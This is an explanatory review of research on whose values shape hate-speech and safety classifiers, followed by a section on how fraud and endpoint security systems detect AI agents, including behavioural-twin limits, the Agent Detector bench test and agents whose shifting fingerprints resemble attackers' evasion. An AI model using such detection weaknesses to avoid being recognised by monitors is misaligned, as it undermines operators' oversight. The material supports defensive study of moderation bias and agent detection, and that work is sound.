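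About 250 Americans, each recruited to represent one of four groups, rated the sentences. The Christians belonged to denominations with high levels of commitment, such as the Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses. Conservatives and liberals had voted for their party's candidate in the last two presidential elections. The ecologically conscious raters had given their concern about the environment the highest possible score. Raters imagined overhearing each sentence in a conversation about a friend who shared their values, and said whether they found it offensive. Five people from each group rated each sentence, and each group's majority vote became a separate label.

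Of the 2,532 sentences, 1,339 were offensive to at least one group, but only 152 were offensive to all four. Each group objected to between 24% and 29% of the sentences. Four detectors that each reproduced one group's labels would flag similar numbers of sentences, but often different ones. The next table shows, for some of the topics, how many of the six sentences each group found offensive.

| What the friend does | Christians | Conservatives | Ecologically conscious | Liberals |
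|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours casino gambling | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favours critical race theory | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects critical race theory | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Favours wearing fur | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Rejects praying | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Favours urinating in public | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

People tended to take offence when a sentence linked their friend to something they disliked or distanced the friend from something they valued. Christians and conservatives objected most when the friend encouraged others to take part, while liberals and ecologically conscious people objected most when the friend prevented others from doing so. Christians' labels correlated at 0.59 with those of conservatives but only 0.14 with those of liberals.

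A panel of five might reflect only its members' quirks, so Wiegand and colleagues recruited a second panel from each group for 200 of the sentences. The majority votes of each group's two panels agreed well, with a kappa between 0.61 and 0.78, so the groups seem to have distinct and fairly stable standards.

### How well the classifiers learned each standard

Wiegand and colleagues scored classifiers by F1, averaged over the offensive and inoffensive classes, with a maximum of 100. A classifier that labels every sentence inoffensive gets about 42.

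| Classifier | Christians | Conservatives | Ecologically conscious | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Smaller model trained on the group's labels | 65.5 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5, asked about the average person | 65.0 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5, asked about the group | 72.0 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Smaller model trained on labels and GPT-5's answers | 76.0 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 80.1 |
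| One human rater from the group | 81.1 | 81.4 | 78.8 | 83.7 |

The smaller model learned little from the labels alone. The researchers tested it on topics absent from its training data, so it had to infer, for example, what Christians think of gambling from their views on other topics. GPT-5 did better without any of the labels, presumably because it had already been trained on a lot of text about what each group believes. The human scores are somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counted toward the majority.

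Asking language models about "the average person" did not produce a neutral standard. With this prompt, all five models in the study matched the labels of liberals and ecologically conscious people better than those of Christians and conservatives. Human raters also matched the liberals' labels best, so the models may have matched liberals better partly because their labels are easier to predict. That cannot explain the result for ecologically conscious people, whose labels were the hardest for human raters to match.

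The study overstates how much people disagree in general, because the researchers chose divisive topics and excluded anyone who said they were hard to offend. It also covers only four American groups. When other crowd workers made up their own offensive remarks, the best automatic classifier scored 77, close to a human rater's 78, partly because these remarks covered more familiar topics and contained more clues.

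### Whose standard should decide

Wang and Song argue for applying one definition to every group. If a detector uses a stricter test for hatred of women than for hatred of Muslims, nobody can use it to compare the two, and women get less protection. A single rule also lets writers know what to expect. But identical words can have different meanings, and a detector that treats a reclaimed slur like a hostile one judges wording consistently while ignoring differences in meaning.

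Someone also has to decide what a single standard should be. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined 448 Arabic posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians that Facebook had removed. Ten Arab raters judged each post. At least seven of them thought that the post broke Facebook's rules and should be removed in only 33% of cases, and they were closely divided on another 15%. The raters would have kept about 12% of the posts that they thought broke the rules, so they disagreed with the rules themselves as well as with how Facebook applied them.

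Wiegand and colleagues favour personalised moderation, with separate standards for people with different values. This suits a filter that hides posts from one reader, or a tool that warns writers before they post. It helps less when a platform must decide whether to remove a post for everyone. It could also harm people outside the group whose standard applies. The raters with the most racist beliefs were the least troubled by anti-Black posts, so a detector built to their standard would leave up more of those posts for Black users to see.

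Keeping several standards in one model is also technically difficult. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on the proportions of votes and another with a separate output for each of 106 raters. Neither improved on the majority-vote version's 58% accuracy on disputed posts, and the second reached only 55%. This is weak evidence against the approach, because accuracy was measured as agreement with the majority, which lowers a model's score for learning a minority's view. The researchers also averaged the 106 outputs, which they admit can hide minority opinions. The version with separate outputs was less confident in its mistakes, which could help a platform send contested posts to a person.

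Another option is to choose openly whose judgement counts. Muhumuza and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each rater would vote and the platform decides how much weight each demographic group gets. They also recommend using raters from the communities a post concerns, but warn that this exposes those raters to more abuse.

Members of a community may still disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to rate posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The study had only six to nine raters per slur, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so it cannot measure opinion in whole communities. But it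 does show that recruiting members of the affected group will not necessarily produce a clear answer. Choosing a jury is a value judgement, and so is relying on whoever signs up for crowd work, but if a platform chooses its jury openly, users can at least dispute the choice.

### Agreement about threats and serious harm

One reply is that threat detectors can rely on norms that nearly everybody shares, such as those against violence, and this has some support. Wiegand and colleagues took 500 phrases of the form "accused of X" from a large collection of web pages and asked raters whether people would generally find X offensive. The majority said yes for 60% of the phrases, including murder and fraud. For the other 40%, such as "being gay" or "not loving Christ", the answer depended on a person's values.

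Raters disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 test posts in HateXplain, but for 405 of those they all considered the post either hateful or offensive and differed only on which. If a platform treats both the same way, the share of disputed posts falls from 50% to 29%.

People who agree that threats are wrong can still disagree about which posts are threats. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), coders read 30,000 posts from Reddit, Parler and a forum for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate). They found it hard to decide whether some posts were actual threats of force, and settled these cases by majority vote. None of these studies compares how people with different values or dialects judge real threats, so it is unclear whether such votes favour one group's reading.

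Only 243 of the 30,000 posts were labeled "violent", so even a 1% false positive rate would produce more false flags than correct ones. If a detector misclassified posts in one dialect more often than others, speakers of that dialect would get a disproportionate share of the false flags, even if every rater opposed violence equally.

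## Language models given particular values and used as moderators

Raters pass their norms on to a hate-speech detector through its labels, but most detectors start from a language model already trained on a great deal of other text. Researchers can test whether the values in that pretraining text also affect what a detector flags by keeping the labels the same and changing only the pretraining text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using news and social media from the American left and right.

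### One model trained on four political collections

Feng and colleagues started with RoBERTa, an older language model, and made four versions by continuing its pretraining, each on one of four collections of text from left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers had used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful. They then trained the original and all four versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled posts and settings each time. They repeated the procedure for misinformation, using about 30,000 news items labelled true or fake.

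The researchers gave the models the Political Compass test to check whether training had shifted their political leanings. Its 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from -10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03, but most of the shifts were small. The test is also unreliable for models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that wording, language and answer format all change a model's position, and that a model which always picks the first option can score as clearly authoritarian. The comparison between the detectors does not depend on the test.

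The next table gives each version's balanced accuracy, out of 100.

| Further pretraining | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 86.01 |

The best version scores less than half a point higher than the worst on hate speech. The scores vary more when Feng and colleagues sort the posts by the group each post targets.

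| Group targeted | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
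| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at finding hatred of minorities, and right-leaning models at finding hatred of dominant groups such as men and white people. The two news versions fit this pattern. The left one scored higher for the first seven groups in the table and the right one for the last three, although the gaps for Jews and white people were only about 0.1 points. The largest gap, for Christians, was 1.8 points.

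The Reddit versions fit the pattern less well. The right-leaning one outperformed the left-leaning one only for white people, and was 2.5 points worse for men. It was also 3.2 points worse for men than the version trained on right-leaning news, a bigger gap than any between left and right. Right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score, or tied for it, in eight of the ten groups. Part of the pattern therefore seems to reflect a detector that was slightly worse at almost everything, perhaps because its training text was less useful, regardless of its politics.

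This table groups posts by whom they target, whereas the dialect studies grouped them by who wrote them. A low score could mean that a group's members see more abuse, or that moderators remove more harmless posts about them. Feng and colleagues give one score per group and no separate false positive rate, so readers cannot tell which from the table. The table also gives no margins of error. The overall hate-speech scores have margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the scores for single groups are probably less certain because they are based on fewer posts.

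The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. The version trained on left-leaning news averaged 91.2 across five right-leaning outlets, including Fox News and Breitbart, and 87.0 across five left-leaning ones. In one pair of examples, both left-leaning versions classified an inaccurate item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices as true, and both right-leaning versions made the same mistake with one quoting Donald Trump on crime. The original RoBERTa classified both items as fake.

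Feng and colleagues suggest combining the partisan versions. Compared with the best single version, the combination raised balanced accuracy from 88.8 to 90.2 on hate speech and from 88.6 to 90.9 on misinformation. Combining models often helps even when they have the same political leaning, so political variety may explain little of the gain.

### Political personas supplied by a prompt

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' politics without any training. They gave six models 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people and had each model take the Political Compass test in the role of each person. For each model, they picked 100 personas from each corner of the compass and had the model moderate the same material in the role of each of the 400. Three text models judged 10,000 posts, and three models that can also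 read images judged 458 memes.

Adding a persona hardly changed average accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. The exception was the small image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. But personas from different corners made different kinds of mistakes, as the results for Llama 3.1 70B show. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

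| Personas given to Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy | Flag rate | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 31.5% | 26% | 20% |
| Authoritarian left | 78.1% | 34.7% | 21% | 22% |
| Libertarian right | 78.2% | 35.2% | 19% | 23% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 36.7% | 17% | 24% |

Accuracy differs by only one percentage point between the first row and the last. In a batch of 10,000 posts, the libertarian-left personas catch about 210 more hateful posts than the authoritarian-right ones but wrongly flag about 310 more harmless posts. Missed hateful posts and wrongly flagged harmless posts count equally toward accuracy, so the two changes nearly cancel. The libertarian-left personas had the highest flag rate in five of the six models.

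Civelli and colleagues also gave the text models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human labellers had marked as hateful. Each cell in the next table gives the share of posts that left-wing personas flagged, then the share that right-wing personas flagged.

| Target of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4%, 47.9% | 54.0%, 37.3% | 69.6%, 51.0% |
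| Left-wingers | 60.5%, 42.0% | 48.4%, 35.1% | 61.2%, 41.4% |
| Democrats | 54.8%, 41.5% | 49.8%, 44.4% | 64.9%, 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6%, 42.5% | 44.1%, 50.4% | 63.1%, 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2%, 40.6% | 45.1%, 51.4% | 55.5%, 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2%, 42.0% | 43.4%, 50.9% | 53.9%, 61.6% |

In the two larger models, personas flagged attacks on their own side more often than opposing personas did, and missed more attacks on their opponents. With a right-wing persona, Llama 3.1 70B missed 59% of the attacks on left-wingers but only 24% of those on right-wingers. Overall, the model flagged 62.8% with left-wing personas and 50.5% with right-wing ones, which on its own would suggest only that left-wing personas are stricter. They were stricter in the smallest model, where they flagged more attacks regardless of the target.

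Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models take on a persona's loyalties more fully, which is plausible, but three models from two families are not enough to establish it. All the political posts were harmful, so they can't be used to test whether a left-wing persona would flag ordinary conservative opinion more often.

Debevc and colleagues' results suggest a smaller effect. They tested eight models with five political personas and systematically varied the rest of the prompt. Asking a model to play a Marxist or a believer in free markets moved its position on the Political Compass by several points. In hate-speech detection, the choice of ideology, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each typically shifted the average probability of a "hate" verdict by 0.02 to 0.14. Rewording the instructions shifted it by 0.06 to 0.10 in all but the smallest model. Operators concerned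 about political personas should probably also consider the effect of ordinary changes in phrasing.

However, these figures pool ten target groups, so opposite shifts for different groups would cancel out, as some of the shifts in Llama 3.1 70B do when all political attacks are combined. The study is good evidence that personas have a modest average effect, but it provides little evidence about whether they favour their own side.

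Debevc and colleagues also measured detection by target group without a persona. Given one hateful and one harmless post chosen at random, the eight models on average scored the hateful one higher 69% of the time when the posts concerned LGBTQ+ people, but only 57% of the time when they concerned women. Each model did worst on posts about either women or Black people. A detector can thus protect some groups better than others even if no one has given it a political outlook, so an experiment on values needs the unmodified model as a baseline.

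### How trained values differ from prompted ones

An operator can read and delete a persona in a detector's prompt, but values acquired in training do not appear there. A model given a partisan persona may also rely partly on stereotypes to imitate how a partisan would moderate, so its behaviour may differ from that of a model trained on what partisans actually write.

Models also do not always express the values they are prompted to have. When Debevc and colleagues asked models to be left-wing and authoritarian, their answers to economic questions moved left about three-quarters of the time, but their answers to social questions went in the authoritarian direction slightly less than half the time, no better than chance. Civelli and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing personas based on the answers the model gave with each one, so a persona counted as authoritarian only if those answers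 were authoritarian.

Whether fine-tuning or prompting has the stronger effect seems to depend on what one measures. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 on the same 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers and the other with left-leaning answers. All the answers were written in dry academic prose and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Each model's answers then moved in the political direction of its training data, even on subjects the data didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Putting five of the training examples into a prompt instead moved the answers the same way but less far.

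The comparison was uneven, with five examples against 200, and some of the change in the trained models was not partisan. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that test for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that test for hard-left ones. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the change.

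In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to give eight models each of 15 values, such as honesty, empathy and justice, and counted how often the target value appeared in essays, poems and other texts on political topics. They found that prompts had a stronger effect in models that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Model | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
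|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretraining only | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured whether a model displays a named value, which a direct instruction is well suited to produce, while Graham and colleagues measured how far an unnamed outlook spreads. An employer or platform that fine-tunes a detector on its own documents is closer to the situation Graham and colleagues studied. Persona experiments could therefore understate the effect of training there, though neither study asked its models to detect anything.

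A moderation model's standards can come from its training or from its prompt. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard 4, which its developers fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms, judges every post by that list by default, and the researchers had to override it to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral, a newer model, takes a policy along with each post. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image moderators by changing the rules while keeping the image the same, and found that existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the new rules.

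### Evidence from refusals and generated text

Researchers have measured the side effects of training models on particular values more often in what the models write than in what they flag. Arora and colleagues gave their modified models 500 harmful instructions, on subjects such as cybercrime and threats, and counted how many each model refused. Models given empathy, honesty or legality as a value refused more often than the originals, while those given violence or deception refused less often. Creativity reduced refusals more than either violence or deception did, although it does not sound dangerous.

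This is relevant to detection because a model usually has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. But refusal also depends on how willing the model is to help. A model trained for creativity may recognise a request for malware as harmful and write the malware anyway, and it might easily flag the same request if someone else had made it. All 500 instructions were harmful, so the test could not measure false alarms. The refusal results also come from models that had both the training and a prompt naming the value, so the effect of training alone is unknown.

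There is some doubt about which values the models learned. Arora and colleagues used a language model to find training examples that expressed each value, and human annotators then checked a sample. The annotators confirmed the value in 99% of the violence examples but only 38% of the empathy examples. Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure to empathy being so common in chatbot answers that people no longer notice it.

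Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how a model's answers depend on whose feedback it learns from in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI-26). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers about gender-related topics. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, each on feedback from one group, using the same number of ratings from each group being compared. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers.

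| Feedback compared | Quality of the generated text | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's, compared with men's | Toxicity | -0.035 |
| Liberals', compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters', compared with Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Ali and colleagues describe these differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, which is small but statistically significant. A more technical decision, how to handle conflicting ratings, had a larger effect. Training on every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback.

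The scores also depend on what GPT-4o-mini rates as toxic or emotionally aware. If men and women have different standards, a model trained on men's feedback could satisfy men and still get worse scores from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which suggests it is generally competent but is little evidence of whose standard it applies. A model that writes less toxic text also will not necessarily flag more of other people's text as toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that identity does affect how people judge others' posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic.

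### Safety classifiers adapted to a language or culture

Some recent studies measure detection directly. They test safety classifiers, which screen what people ask a chatbot or what it answers, and adapt them to a particular place. Before adaptation, many do badly in languages other than English. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 caught 70% of harmful prompts in English but only 18% in German, 20% in French and 11% in Japanese. Different values are unlikely to explain such a large gap between English and German. The classifier had probably learned too little about harmful requests in German to recognise most of them.

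Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned another classifier, Llama Guard 3, on about 16,000 prompts from Taiwan. They tested both versions on 665 more prompts, 133 of which their annotators judged unsafe. The original missed 58 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 safe ones. The fine-tuned version missed about 8 and wrongly flagged 1.

Most of this improvement seems to come from a better grasp of the language. About 69% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed were phrased as gossipy questions, a habit of Taiwanese internet slang that can disguise an insult or a wish for a group's disappearance. Others contained Taiwanese Hokkien words written phonetically in Chinese characters. A moderator with the same values as the annotators would still miss these prompts if it did not understand them.

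The errors of Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, look more like a difference in standards. On its strict setting, it wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, including what the war might mean for relations with China. Chu and colleagues regard this as ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan, though the subject is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. Qwen3Guard evidently identified the topic correctly, but by its standard, a person in Taiwan who has everyday discussions about politics would be an outsider.

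Eighteen prompts is a small sample, and the results depend on the setting. Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the strict setting counts the controversial ones as unsafe. Counting them as safe cuts the false positive rate to about a third but lets more unsafe prompts through. An operator could therefore remove many of these false alarms without retraining, by deciding that controversial subjects are acceptable.

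The test also favoured the adapted classifier, because its training and test prompts came from the same pool and the same annotators had judged the difficult cases. The classifier could have learned the annotators' habits along with Taiwanese norms. Its F1 score also rose from 0.538 to 0.645 on ToxicChat, a general test unrelated to Taiwan, so some of the gain must come from something other than local knowledge, such as practice with real conversations.

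Even the mix of training examples affects who gets flagged. Chu and colleagues' classifier had a false positive rate of 0.9% when trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and 0.2% when only 7% of the training prompts were unsafe. Leaving out the unsafe prompts they had generated with a language model raised the rate to 1.7%. All three versions learned from the same annotators' judgements, so a change in the false positive rate after retraining is weak evidence of a change in values.

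*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset, with 870,000 synthetic examples in each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia. The examples cover food, festivals, politics and other subjects where local knowledge matters. Existing classifiers let through, for example, a prompt based on the assumption that everyone in Indonesia is Muslim. On a measure of how highly a classifier ranks harmful items, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 out of 100 for prompts and 75.2 for chatbot answers. ShieldGemma, a strong general classifier from Google, scored 75.1 and 55.2.

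Language models wrote and labelled all of SEA-Guard's training examples, and native speakers who checked a sample found that about 8% of it was both poorly written and poorly labelled. SEA-Guard's scores combine misses and false alarms, so they do not show whether it flags fewer harmless people in Southeast Asia or mainly catches more harm.

The same ambiguity affects the political experiments. The four collections that Feng and colleagues used differ in subject, style and quality as well as in values. For example, right-leaning news may discuss hostility towards Christians more often, so a detector trained on it could recognise such hostility better simply because it has seen more of it. Feng and colleagues' advice for detecting white supremacists' hate speech is consistent with this explanation. They suggest further pretraining on text from communities that criticise white supremacy, which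 would teach a model those communities' values and also a great deal about white supremacists.

Personas avoid the problem of familiarity because a prompt of a few sentences adds almost no knowledge about the groups under attack. The own-side pattern in the larger models is therefore the clearest evidence here that an outlook can change what a model flags, though only an outlook adopted on request. For testing trained values, the paired left-leaning and right-leaning answers that Graham and colleagues wrote would be better training material than newspapers or Reddit, because both versions cover the same questions in the same style. Graham and colleagues also wrote a politically balanced version. Researchers could train a detector on each of the three sets and test all three detectors on harmful and harmless posts about each group. Any shift shared by all three would suggest familiarity, while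 a difference between the left and right versions would be much harder to explain without values.

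## AI agents seen by security and fraud systems built around people

Security and fraud systems mostly learned what is normal from people, but some of the activity they score now comes from AI agents. A customer may ask an agent to check a bill or book a flight, and an employee may have one write and run code. Google's insider-threat detector does not cover these agents, but systems on websites and company laptops usually score them, using features that designers chose with people and malware in mind.

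### Why a harmless agent can look like an attack

People read before they click, move the mouse unevenly and make typing mistakes. A program can complete a form in a fraction of a second, send requests at regular intervals and control a browser without a mouse. Fraud systems treat this behavior as suspicious because attackers use programs too, for example to try stolen passwords in bulk.

Security software on laptops looks for processes that keep a connection open to a remote server and also start shells, which are programs that run typed commands. Malware often behaves this way when an attacker controls it remotely. A coding agent also behaves this way, because it sends text to a language model's servers, receives a command, runs it in a shell and sends back the result.

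*How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) records what a website could observe when Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, looked up a bin-collection day. Muse's browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome on Linux and connected through home networks in southern California, so neither its name nor its address was unusual. But it drew its graphics in software, whereas every human visitor's device reported a real graphics card, and its clicking and typing also distinguished it from people. The browser reported London time, which matched Loosemore's time zone but not the Californian address, and a fraud system might flag a human customer for that mismatch. The test covered one Muse account over three days, and Loosemore calls it quick and dirty.

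A group of agents can stand out even when each one looks ordinary. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes a case from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In September 2026 a telecom carrier's site began receiving automated visitors that signed in, reviewed bills and added devices to carts while posing as a desktop browser. When a new version of the browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98% of the automated traffic switched within 48 hours. The carrier's defences scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and let the traffic continue under monitoring.

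Until recently, security systems could reasonably treat automation as a sign of harm. Hinton (2026), in *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, another seller of bot detection, on logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps at its customers' sites from July to September 2026. Arkose judged 7.9% of sessions by known bots to be legitimate, against 77.4% of sessions by AI agents. If those judgments are right, these percentages would be the false discovery rates for a site that blocked all automation. The comparison makes agents look somewhat better than they are, because Arkose counted only named products as AI agents and put attackers' home-made agents among the bots.

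### Behavioural twins

One response is to recognise agents first and then judge them by a separate standard. Canale and Soulis (2026) wanted to find agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, they argue that behaviour alone is not enough even to recognise an agent.

The information a detector can observe about a program falls into two categories, behaviour and identity. Behaviour covers the processes the program starts and the number, timing and size of its connections. Identity covers names, such as those of the software, its publisher and the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same way but have different identities. For example, one script contacts Anthropic's servers every five seconds and sends commands to a shell. Its twin is identical except that it contacts the public index of Python packages.

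A detector that depends only on behaviour gives the same result for any two programs that behave identically. If one is an AI agent and the other is not, the detector must either miss the agent or flag the other program by mistake. More training data would not help, because the detector receives the same input in both cases.

Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, so its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins. They argue that a developer's laptop runs many such programs. For instance, installing a software package often involves downloading files over an encrypted connection and running scripts in a shell.

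A behavioural detector that measured timing closely might separate real agents from ordinary automation, because a model's answer arrives in a distinctive stream and the agent's next command tends to follow it. Canale and Soulis leave this to future work. Kevin Gosschalk, the chief executive of Arkose, told Hinton that the company already recognises agents partly by the timing of an AI reasoning loop, but he gave no error rate.

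### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components (such as a program that queries a model but cannot act on the answer) and 9 harmless workloads, and ran each five times on one Windows laptop. Of the harmless workloads, three were twins of agents, five were developers' tasks such as installing a package, and one repeatedly ran a version-control tool. The table counts a program as flagged if a detector flagged it in most of its runs.

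| Detector | What it flags | Agents caught | Twins flagged | Other harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Programs named like a known AI tool | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | Script-running programs with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with both | 10 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
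| Agent Detector | Programs with signs of an AI service or tool, combined with their behaviour | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The list of names failed because the synthetic agents were home-made scripts with no product name. Both behavioural rules missed an agent whose model ran on the laptop and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The broad rule flagged a real coding agent among the laptop's everyday software, but it also flagged a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

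Agent Detector did so well partly because of how Canale and Soulis, who wrote it, set up the test. They had corrected the program after earlier runs on the same bench, in which it wrongly flagged the version-control loop and missed four agents. In the final runs it caught two of the agents only three times out of five. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. If they were a random sample, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in four would still have a 7.5% chance of flagging none of them.

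The synthetic agents had no working language model either. Most contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, were rejected, and ran a harmless command. They and their twins were designed to behave identically, so the test cannot show how closely real agents resemble ordinary automation.

Agent Detector also has more difficulty identifying services in normal use than it did in the bench tests. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only it uses, but other providers share theirs with unrelated sites. For these providers, Agent Detector relies on the laptop's temporary record of recently looked-up site names, and in a separate trial it could no longer identify any of the connections after five minutes. It normally scans once an hour, whereas the bench scans began seconds after each agent started. It found an intermittently active agent in only 15 of 40 scans, and missed one that reached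 its model through an unlisted intermediary.

The experiment tests whether a detector can tell agents from other programs, not whether it can tell harmless agents from attacks. Canale and Soulis consider the second question less relevant to an employer, who mainly needs to know whether a tool is approved.

### Agents at logins and checkouts

A website has to tell a customer's AI agent from an attack. Most figures on how well sites do this come from companies that sell detection and benefit if agents seem common and hard to recognise.

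Arkose found that named agents made up only about 1 in 5,200 of the sessions it protected, although 65.2% of its customers had encountered agents at logins, checkouts or similar steps by the end of September. In a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

The personal agent Instinct keeps changing the technical details that identify its device and switches between home and mobile networks, as attackers do to avoid blocks. Arkose rated 96.8% of Instinct's sessions as medium or high risk, compared with 24.9% for Muse, another personal agent, but linked no sessions from either agent to an attack. Much of an agent's apparent risk therefore seems to depend on how its maker built it.

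If all these sessions were harmless, the two percentages would be false positive rates for a detector that flags anything of medium risk or above. But fraud can take weeks to discover, and Muse launched only on 8 September, so it may be too early to know whether they were. Meta is an Arkose customer. Each site decides how to respond to a risk rating, so a flagged session isn't necessarily blocked. Gosschalk says only that many companies are becoming less willing to let agents log in.

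None of these figures measures the rate at which sites wrongly block legitimate agents. PYMNTS's *Nine Out of Ten Firms Struggle to Manage Bot Traffic* (2026), which reports a survey produced with the identity-checking company Trulioo, gives a false positive rate of 2.7% for digital transactions at firms with annual revenue of $50 million to $250 million. That rate covers customers in general, so it could easily hide a problem with agents. For example, if Arkose's customers had blocked every legitimate session by a named agent, they would have lost only about 0.015% of all their sessions.

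Other tests suggest that many sites block too little automation to stop most agents. The detection company DataDome sent ten automated visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through, according to Rijo (2026) in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. In a test by Resemble AI, six bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while Resemble's own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) notes in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that these figures come without a sample size. Letting a legitimate agent through does no harm, but a malicious program using the same disguise would get through too.

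### Signatures and impostors

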